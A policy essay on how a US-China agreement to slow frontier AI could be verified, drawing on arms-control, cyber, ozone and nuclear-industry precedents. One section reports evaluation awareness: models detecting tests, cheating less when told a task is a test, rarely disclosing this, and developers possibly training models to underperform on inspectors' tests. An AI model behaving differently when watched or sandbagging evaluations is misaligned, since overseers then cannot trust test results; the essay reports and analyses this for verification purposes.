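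Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They would see more of a company's daily work than visiting inspectors would, but a rival government would still have to believe that they were independent of both the company and the state that licensed it.

A secret project also needs staff, any of whom might report it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or 94%. With 30 people it would be 26%. A careful violator would therefore involve few people, choose them for loyalty and watch them closely. One harsh punishment could also silence everyone, so their chances of reporting would not be independent.

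Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make reporting easier. Employees could confidentially read what their employer had declared, so that they would recognise a false statement. Each employee would regularly meet an inspector in person, which would make it harder for a government to cut off contact between them. Inspectors would ask only about compliance with the agreement, to protect other secrets. Rewards and anonymous reporting might also help.

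Whistleblowing might not work in China, because a government that had approved the violation would also control the police and the courts. American employees would have more legal protection, but they might be prosecuted if they passed classified information to Chinese inspectors. Whistleblowing will also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, since fewer people will know what a company is doing.

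### Why passing a test proves little

Arms inspectors can often rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a neutron detector that distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show what an AI model will do. Testers have to give the model tasks and watch how it responds, and the results are unreliable if it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

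Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. OpenAI compared how six of its models behaved in a test and in similar real work. In 57% to 84% of the test cases, but only 5% to 24% of the real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

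A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave normally, so OpenAI's percentages do not show how many results were misleading. Anthropic has looked in the model's internal activity for signs that this suspicion affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The paper criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of how the model's behaviour changed.

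Two studies suggest that a model's behaviour can change in either direction when the model can tell it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a behaviour test. The older Fable 5.1's cheating rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

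OpenAI's comparison of how well its models obeyed warnings found the opposite. All six models did worse in the test than in real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points, Infobae reports. They seem to have misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed that they should respect the warnings, but in only 23% when they thought the testers wanted them to resist malicious instructions. The real cases matched the test only roughly. Even so, a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

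Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. In UK AISI's tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified 80% of evaluations but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. So when Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

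All these studies involved developers who wanted accurate results, but a government trying to evade an agreement would want misleading ones. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that people could instruct a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A developer could also train its model to fail hacking exercises that looked like an inspector's and to perform normally otherwise. Passing a difficult hacking exercise shows that a model has the ability, but failing one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. To verify a promise to block dangerous models, inspectors would therefore need to see how the developer had trained a model, as well as its answers.

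### What could start now, and what would it reveal?

Washington and Beijing might reject a good verification method because it exposed their secrets. Model weights, training methods and users' data are very valuable to a competitor, and a sensor in a rival's data centre could also be a spying device. The two sides could reduce that risk by using sensors with the same simple, published design, keeping them off the internet, and taking apart a random sample of them.

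Re-running a training segment is more sensitive because the inspector's computers need the weights and the data. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply the computers and make sure nobody tampered with them. The inspected side would control everything that left the room and might release only a "pass" or "fail". A newer technique, confidential computing, uses the chip's security features to let an agreed program read both sides' encrypted data without showing it to either. AISI has piloted it with Anthropic. It is not yet secure enough to withstand a determined government, since researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions and related features in 2024 alone.

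| Method | When it could start | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence work | Now, without the other side's consent | Little that governments don't already try to learn |
| Counting chips on site | Now, if inspectors are allowed in | The location and size of data centres |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Now, with little preparation | Company secrets, if the questions are too broad |
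| Power meters | After more testing, and possibly the production of millions of sensors | Roughly what kind of work the chips are doing |
| Re-running training segments | After building clusters that both sides trust | Weights, code and data, unless the cluster is secure |
| Location checks by chips | Probably after changes to the hardware | A chip's approximate position |
| Usage records kept by chips | Probably years away | Almost everything, unless encryption holds |

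Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research, though one kind of secure monitoring device that would fit existing chips might take less than two years to design and test. They also argued that access can often replace technology. For example, a government that let inspectors live beside its data centres would need fewer chips with built-in verification features.

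Koopmanschap and Barten add a crude but dependable option for cases where inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing. The owner can switch the chips off, and inspectors can check that they stay off. A complete halt at a declared site is therefore easier to verify today than the slowdown Amodei wants, which would require inspectors to distinguish permitted from forbidden training on running chips.

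## Have rival powers kept earlier agreements on dangerous technologies?

Rival powers have kept some agreements on dangerous technologies for decades and broken others almost at once. American and Soviet leaders used their hotline in several crises, and their navies mostly followed the rules they had agreed for encounters at sea. But the Soviet Union secretly violated the biological weapons ban on a huge scale. It destroyed the missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned, though the United States later accused Russia of building a new one. China seems to have hacked far fewer American companies around the time it promised to stop stealing their secrets, but to have resumed the hacking within about three years.

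### A hotline and rules for warships

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, officials had to decode and translate every message between Washington and Moscow. One long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took the Americans nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. The delay convinced both governments that they needed a direct link, according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore.

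The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, and it opened in August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones so that each side could translate messages carefully and think before replying. Operators tested it every hour. The agreement did not limit either side's weapons.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first important use in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. The AI incident line would serve a similar purpose if a runaway agent's actions looked like a deliberate attack.

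In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a nuclear war. Their threshold for notification was much easier to define than the one AI negotiators need, because a possible nuclear explosion is easier to recognise than a dangerous AI incident.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more ordinary danger. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and harassing each other for years. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement required crews to keep clear of the other side's ships, use agreed signals, give notice of dangerous exercises and stop aiming guns and missiles at each other in mock attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

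Serious incidents became rarer but didn't stop. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The yearly meetings still continued through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostile early 1980s. Neither navy wanted an accidental war, both gave up little by following the rules, and the officers could usually settle complaints without involving politicians.

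A warship's crew can also see when someone is pointing a gun at their ship, whereas most violations of an AI agreement would be harder for outsiders to see.

### The calls China did not take

The United States and China have three hotlines, but these have a poor record in crises. RSIS lists one between the presidents, set up in 1998 after a crisis in the Taiwan Strait; one between the defence ministries, set up in 2008; and one for incidents in space.

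In May 2021, Pentagon officials told reporters that China's top military officer had not responded to three attempts to arrange a call. The state-run Global Times replied that China had already offered a conversation with its defence minister, according to The San Juan Daily Star. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, within hours, but Wei declined the call. China's defence ministry confirmed this and blamed the United States for failing to create the right conditions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

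The equipment worked on that occasion, but Wei refused to use it. Beijing often withholds military contact to show displeasure. It cancelled several sets of military talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and agreed to resume them only when Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023. Some Chinese strategists also suspect that dependable crisis lines would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast.

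The American and Chinese armed forces agreed in 2014 on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. China objects to American patrols near its coast and may want them to feel dangerous, whereas the Soviet and American navies both wanted fewer accidents.

An AI warning might get a better reception than Austin's call, because a government has an obvious reason to listen when a dangerous agent is heading for its own networks. A government that suspects the other side would find it harder to get an explanation. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, has suggested a "no-blame" hotline for suspected AI incidents, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. The AI line could also be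 modeled on the 1963 line and carry written messages to technical staff on permanent duty, so that a warning would arrive even when no minister was willing to talk.

### A ban without inspectors

Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It set up no inspection body. A country that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States could each veto any action.

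The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from the plant but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

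Despite its size, Biopreparat kept its biological weapons work secret from the public for well over a decade, because the Soviet state controlled where employees could travel and severely punished disclosure. Any AI agreement that depends on employees to report violations could fail for the same reasons.

The United States ended its biological weapons programme, but President Nixon had given it up in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. American commanders had little need for biological weapons because they had nuclear ones. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the United States couldn't prove that it was keeping the ban.

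In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection system that diplomats had spent years drafting. It argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of its drug companies and biological defence laboratories. Both arguments would also apply to inspections of AI laboratories.

Amodei's proposed ban on making biological weapons with AI would have the same weakness, since it would give each government little assurance about the other's secret military research. It might still be useful against terrorists, because neither government wants them to have such weapons.

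### A treaty with inspectors

President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By the deadline of June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union first exchanged lists of the missiles covered and their locations. Inspectors checked the lists on site, watched the missiles being destroyed, and could make short-notice visits for ten years afterward. Each side also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The American factory, in Magna, Utah, belonged to a private company, Hercules, so a rival's inspectors have already worked at the gates of a private business.

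The ban was easier to check because it was total. An inspector who found one missile of a banned type had found a violation, whereas under a treaty that allowed each side 500, inspectors would have had to count them all. A complete halt to AI training would be easier to check than a slowdown for the same reason.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence officials thought Russia had tried to disguise the violation. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was not meant for use on land. They said Russia tested the missile that way, then tested it from a mobile launcher at less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal, but together they let Russia develop a missile that could fly a banned distance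 from a truck.

Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. After five years of complaints, the United States left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also objected that China had never joined and could build as many such missiles as it wanted.

The treaty therefore failed even though the violation was noticed. In terms of the companies' game, the chance of detection, *q*, was high, but the penalty, *P*, was too small to make Russia give up the missile. An AI agreement between only two countries could also lose its value if developers in a third country caught up.

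### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The nearest precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China is the promise on cyber operations that Obama and Xi made in Washington on 25 September 2015. Cyber tools, like AI, leave few physical objects to count. Republic World reports that before the Beijing summit in May 2026, some analysts proposed a similar commitment to reduce malicious uses of AI.

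The United States had been raising pressure on China for more than two years. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant linked a Chinese military unit to intrusions at 141 companies. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, its first hacking charges against agents of a state. An executive order in April 2015 allowed Obama to impose sanctions for serious hacking. By that summer his administration seemed ready to sanction Chinese state-owned companies and senior officials under the order, and such sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's visit. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

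The deal had four main parts, which Morrison (2019), in *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*, sets out:

- Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking in order to give its companies a commercial advantage.
- Each would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help about malicious activity online.
- The two would promote international norms for how states behave in cyberspace.
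- Senior officials would hold a dialogue on cybercrime twice a year and set up a hotline.

The agreement left ordinary spying alone. It also contained no inspections and no penalties, though the threat of sanctions remained in the background.

The Obama-Xi hacking agreement was vague about technology with both military and civilian uses. If Chinese hackers stole navigation software from an American company, Beijing could say it wanted the software for its armed forces. Experts told CyberScoop that attacks on private defence contractors fell into a "gray area" (*Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement*).

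### Did the hacking fall?

The best-known evidence comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), in which the security company FireEye examined 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It found 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

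But the fall began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit in September 2015 and suspected that Beijing had arranged it to avoid embarrassment. It treated the agreement as part of a longer change and suggested three broader causes: Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and stopping officials from using state resources for their own purposes; published reports had exposed Chinese operations; and the United States had begun to indict hackers and threaten sanctions. FireEye has an interest in the second explanation, because Mandiant wrote the most famous report.

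The size of the fall is uncertain too. FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks, and a critic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* called the sample small. FireEye's chart also counts "active" compromises, so an intrusion that lasted a year probably appears in twelve monthly figures. If the monthly figures counted only new intrusions, a few months like April 2014 would account for all 262. Some of the decline may therefore be due to companies expelling hackers faster. Victims also often take months to discover an intrusion, so FireEye's June 2016 report may have missed some of the latest ones. It may also have missed intrusions by more skilled hackers, who are harder to detect.

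The hacking never stopped completely. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups got into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used in them. FireEye didn't observe them taking data, so it couldn't show that these intrusions broke the promise. It also couldn't tell how far the Chinese government directed each group, since some were contractors, criminals or patriotic volunteers.

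Despite these gaps, many American security executives and government advisers at first thought China was keeping its promise, as Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported. The officials held their dialogue in December 2015 and twice in 2016, and agreed on guidelines for requesting help. China made similar promises to Britain, Canada and Australia.

### When did China break the promise?

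By 2018 the American government was accusing China of breaking the cyber agreement. In November Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said Chinese behaviour had worsened over the past year and was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, according to C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018). Attorney General Jeff Sessions said the commitment "has not been kept", according to the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018). The office was imposing tariffs on China for these practices when it wrote the update, so it had a reason to present the strongest case.

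Some of that evidence is weaker than it looks. The update describes an indictment of Chinese intelligence officers and hackers for trying to steal the design of a jet engine. Prosecutors announced the charges in October 2018 but dated the campaign from 2010 to May 2015, before the agreement. A November 2017 indictment covered the theft of files from the navigation company Trimble in early 2016. That theft was commercial and came after the agreement, but prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering it.

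The security companies' reports are better evidence of a change. According to the trade office, from mid-2017 the companies saw what appeared to be Chinese state hackers attacking firms in fields such as AI, robotics and medical devices, and FireEye saw inactive groups become active again.

Even then, the volume of attacks was apparently lower than before the agreement. Joyce himself said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since it was made, according to the South China Morning Post. Michael Moss, an American intelligence official, had told the Senate in August 2018 that Chinese activity was still at "significantly lower" volumes than before September 2015. Morrison warns that the government published no official statistics, so nobody outside it could check.

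Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return. China may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement to win diplomatic credit while it moved the work from easily detected military hackers to more skilful ones in the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have kept the promise until relations worsened, when tariffs and restrictions on Chinese companies left it little to gain from complying. The timing slightly favours the first explanation, because the security companies saw activity rise from 2017 and the first of these tariffs began only in July 2018. But Trump had threatened tariffs since his 2016 campaign, so Chinese officials could have expected relations to worsen.

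In either case, pressure seems to have mattered more than the agreement's text. John Carlin, who oversaw the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, pointed to the 2014 indictments when asked about the fall for MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. The indictments came in May of that year, about when FireEye's figures began to fall. The agreement probably helped extend a decline that had already begun and brought perhaps two years of better behaviour, but it did not produce a lasting change in policy.

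### What do the statistics say about treaties?

Individual cases can mislead, because famous successes and failures attract the most attention. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a broader review in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, then combined the results of the 82 better ones.

Poirier and Hoffman found in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime matters had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Systems for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

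Inspection and enforcement usually work together. Inspections that can't lead to a penalty may change little, as the end of the INF Treaty suggests, and a government can't fairly punish a violation that nobody has detected.

The review also covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the INF Treaty, the Incidents at Sea agreement and the 2015 promise. That makes it weak evidence about a deal between Washington and Beijing alone. However, it found that treaties tended to have less effect when more countries negotiated them, which hints that a two-country deal could work better. Poirier and Hoffman suggest this is because negotiators weaken the text to satisfy everyone.

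The method also has problems. The researchers converted every result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. This lets them compare effects on child labour with effects on pollution, but a small effect in a large study can score higher than a large effect in a small one. Governments may also write the toughest rules for the hardest problems, which would make those rules look less effective than they are. The finding on enforcement is useful guidance, but it doesn't prove that adding sanctions to an AI treaty would make it work.

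### Which lessons apply to AI?

| Technology | Who controls it? | Speed of change | Civilian uses | What can a rival observe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warships at sea | Navies | Slow | None | Ships and their behaviour |
| Biological weapons | Mostly state laboratories | Slow at first | Medicines and vaccines | Very little |
| Medium-range missiles | Armed forces and their suppliers | Slow | None | Missiles, launchers and factories |
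| Commercial hacking | Governments, contractors and criminals | Fast | The same skills protect networks | Intrusions that victims discover |
| Frontier AI | Mostly private companies | Very fast | Nearly all of its uses | Chips and large data centres, but not copies of a model |

Frontier AI most resembles hacking and biology, where the agreements did worst. The missile treaty did much better, but AI lacks most of the conditions that helped it succeed. Inspectors can count chips, and they could watch the gates of a private data centre as they did at a missile plant in Utah, but they could not stop someone copying a model's weights. A limit on training would also need frequent revision, whereas the treaty's definition of a banned missile stayed useful for three decades.

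The 2015 promise shows how private actors can weaken a deal. Each government agreed not to steal or "knowingly support" theft, so it could blame hackers it claimed not to control. A Chinese company that distilled an American model without help from the state would not break that promise. An AI agreement should therefore make each government responsible for every frontier developer on its territory, whether or not officials knew what the developer was doing.

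Wording matters just as much for technology with both civilian and military uses. The biological weapons ban depends on whether work has a peaceful purpose, and the hacking promise depends on whether a theft was for commercial advantage, so a violator of either can claim an innocent motive. The naval rules instead prohibited acts a witness could describe, such as aiming a gun. For AI, "notify us within 24 hours if your agents enter a network in our country" would be easier to apply than "do not use AI irresponsibly".

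Regular meetings between specialists are also worth copying. Naval officers kept theirs going through years of poor relations, while the cyber dialogue faltered after three years. Officials held another round in October 2017, but Morrison reports that the dialogue may then have been suspended because of the trade dispute. The AI dialogue faces the same risk. One meeting a year would be too few, since AI changes much faster than warships.

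Warnings and accident rules are the safest part of these precedents to copy, because both sides can benefit from them even while they distrust each other. A promise to hold back a valuable capability also requires leverage against violations. China changed its behaviour when the United States had a specific sanction ready and Xi had a visit to protect, while Russia kept its missile when the United States had no comparable leverage. A government that wanted a binding limit on AI would have to decide in advance how it would respond to a violation, and be willing to carry out that response.

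## When has industry helped bring about an international agreement?

The naval and missile agreements dealt with equipment that belonged to governments. Private companies own most frontier models, so the closer precedents are treaties that governments could carry out only through private industry. Chemical companies eventually supported two of these, on the ozone layer and on chemical weapons. Drug companies were much warier of inspections for biological weapons, and governments never agreed on any.

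### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and expanded foam insulation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drifted into the upper atmosphere and released chlorine, which destroyed the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont had more than half of US CFC production capacity and almost a quarter of the world's.

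DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). It also urged Congress to wait two or three years for that research, and warned that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Consumers didn't wait for the research, and in 1975 the household products company Johnson Wax announced that it would drop CFCs from its sprays. Other brands followed, and the US government then moved to end most aerosol uses, but European governments did not. DuPont and other American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market, and their surplus factories kept prices low for over a decade.

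In the early 1980s the danger seemed smaller, because the National Academy of Sciences had cut its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped paying for research into alternatives to CFCs. The substitutes it had found were either too toxic, or too expensive to sell while CFCs were legal.

In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They hadn't proved what caused it, but the hole alarmed the public. In June 1986, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tested. One of them, Joe Steed, also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. In September, DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFCs.

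Limits would also create a market for the substitutes, which DuPont expected to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs. At those prices, a company that sold only 40% of its former volume would earn two to four times its former revenue, though its costs would rise too. Few competitors had the skill to make the new chemicals. Refrigerator makers could afford the higher price because the coolant was a small part of their costs.

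Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by 2000. In March 1988, scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The environmental lawyer David Doniger told the Los Angeles Times that the company's change of position was late but better than none (*Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*).

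DuPont said that science alone had driven the decision, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that its managers had already made the commercial choice in 1986. A hostile account, *Du Pont*, claims that the industry had always planned to control the market for replacements, which is hard to reconcile with DuPont's decision to drop its research on them. Smith (1998) credits the company with lobbying for stronger limits than governments had planned, whereas Maxwell and Briscoe report that it wanted 20 to 30 years for the change when American regulators wanted ten. By 1991, however, DuPont had substitutes to sell and was encouraging Washington to speed up.

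Two provisions helped bring in reluctant countries. From 1990 the protocol barred members from importing CFCs from countries outside it, and it later extended the ban to products that contained them, such as refrigerators. In June 1990 rich countries, which had consumed more than 80% of CFCs, agreed to set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Governments have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls, and a UN-backed scientific panel reported in January 2023 that the ozone layer was on course to recover over most of the world by about 2040. Cheating has been rare and detectable. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers used air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell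 again after Beijing acted against illegal producers. Neighbouring countries could not detect a secretly trained AI model by sampling the air.

### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and sends international inspectors into ordinary factories, because many of the weapons' ingredients also have peaceful uses. According to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, one solvent for ballpoint-pen ink can also be used to make mustard gas. American companies worried that inspections would expose their secrets, create legal liability and cost too much.

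Chemical companies helped to write the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. CSIS (2004), a Washington think tank, later called the American chemical industry a valuable partner in designing the inspections. The ban itself cost companies almost nothing, because they had no chemical weapons business to lose. The ICCA, the industry's international association, wants any controls to apply everywhere, so that no company's rivals escape the burden, and to protect confidential information. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the industry's main lobby warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out.

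Before any inspection, companies declare what they did with the listed chemicals in the past year and what they plan for the next. If the quantities exceed a threshold, inspectors may visit to check the declarations and confirm that the work is commercial, according to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that handles inspections in the United States.

Before a visit, BIS advises companies to identify the information they need to protect. In the most sensitive cases, the host government and the inspectors negotiate which rooms and records the inspectors may see. If the government withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. The final report contains only data on compliance, according to The Trench's *OPCW and industry*. The OTA, which advised Congress on technology, concluded in 1993 that inspectors could not gather enough information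 without some risk to trade secrets, but companies could reduce the risk by preparing.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the system, carried out 241 industrial inspections a year in the late 2010s, when about 5,000 sites were open to inspection. That works out to an average of about one visit per site every 20 years, though inspectors went more often to plants that handled the most dangerous chemicals.

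### The biological inspections that never began

From 1995 governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, as Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The 2001 draft protocol resembled the inspection system for chemical weapons in many ways. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, it would have required countries to declare the laboratories and factories most easily turned to weapons work. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of these and investigated accusations of cheating. The Acronym Institute reported that about fifty countries wanted to finish the talks when the US ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft on 25 July.

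The evidence suggests that drug and biotechnology companies contributed to the failure of the talks, but it doesn't show that they caused it. NTI writes that the companies' scepticism hampered the talks, and Mahley cited the danger to confidential business information. But he denied that the drug industry's lobbying had decided the matter, according to USINFO (2001), a US government information service. He also argued, in a passage that Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, that methods that worked for other weapons would not work for biological ones. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed anyway because some countries wanted to weaken the convention.

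Drug companies did not refuse every kind of inspection. A joint paper by their American lobby and the Federation of American Scientists, available from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2016), suggested adapting the chemical treaty's rules on access. More than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers also helped CSIS plan trial inspections, but CSIS published that work three years after the talks collapsed. Chemical companies had done their trial inspections while diplomats were still writing the chemical treaty.

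Drug companies also had more to lose than chemical companies, whose plants handle tonnes of material. A biotechnology company's most valuable possession may be a microbial strain that a visitor could grow from a trace on a swab. AI companies have a similar problem with model weights. If they want inspections that governments will accept, they would do well to help design and rehearse them before formal negotiations begin.

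### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

Companies can also set rules for themselves. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, they did so because they recognised that one company's actions affected all of them.

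By 2010 INPO was sending about 20 people, including engineers from other companies, to each site every two years. The team stayed for two weeks, and INPO graded the plant from one to five. Once a year INPO's president met all the chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade, and any executive whose plant had received a four had to explain why. INPO paid its staff about as much as the industry did, which helped it keep experts, but the money came entirely from companies' fees. Karpf worries about embedded evaluators for AI being funded the same way.

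INPO had more than peer pressure behind it. The industry's insurer charged plants with poor grades more, and the NRC could shut them down. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors had reported employees asleep on the job, INPO's criticism helped remove several top executives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) says that INPO orchestrated the dismissals by leaking damaging information to the regulator. When some members challenged INPO's authority in its first five years, the industry responded by strengthening that authority, according to CSIS (2011).

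American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% by the late 2000s. Claims Journal (2010) reported that executives gave INPO much of the credit. Running time measures reliability more than safety, and federal rules also changed after the accident. Still, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than his own agency's, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

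The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl led nuclear operators on both sides of the Cold War to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. An international team carried out its first peer review in Hungary in 1992. WANO's members now run more than 460 reactors, including American, Russian and Chinese ones. Companies from rival countries can therefore inspect each other's dangerous equipment, but there is no world regulator to act on WANO's findings.

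The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant was a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) when a tsunami wrecked the plant in 2011. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) judged the accident preventable, because the company and the Japanese regulator had fallen short of international practice in assessing tsunami risk. WANO then began reviewing plants every four years instead of every six, and giving chief executives a numerical ranking, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*. Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* reported that WANO's chairman also proposed letting it disclose a plant's problems if the operator failed to fix them.

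### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's own programme, Responsible Care, had a weaker regulator behind it and no penalties in practice. American companies adopted it in 1989, when the public still associated the whole industry with the leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress.

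In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether membership reduced pollution. They used reports from 3,606 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more toxic chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry that year. The companies that joined were already dirtier than average. Members then improved more slowly than non-members in one statistical model, but there was no significant difference in another that corrected for lasting differences between companies.

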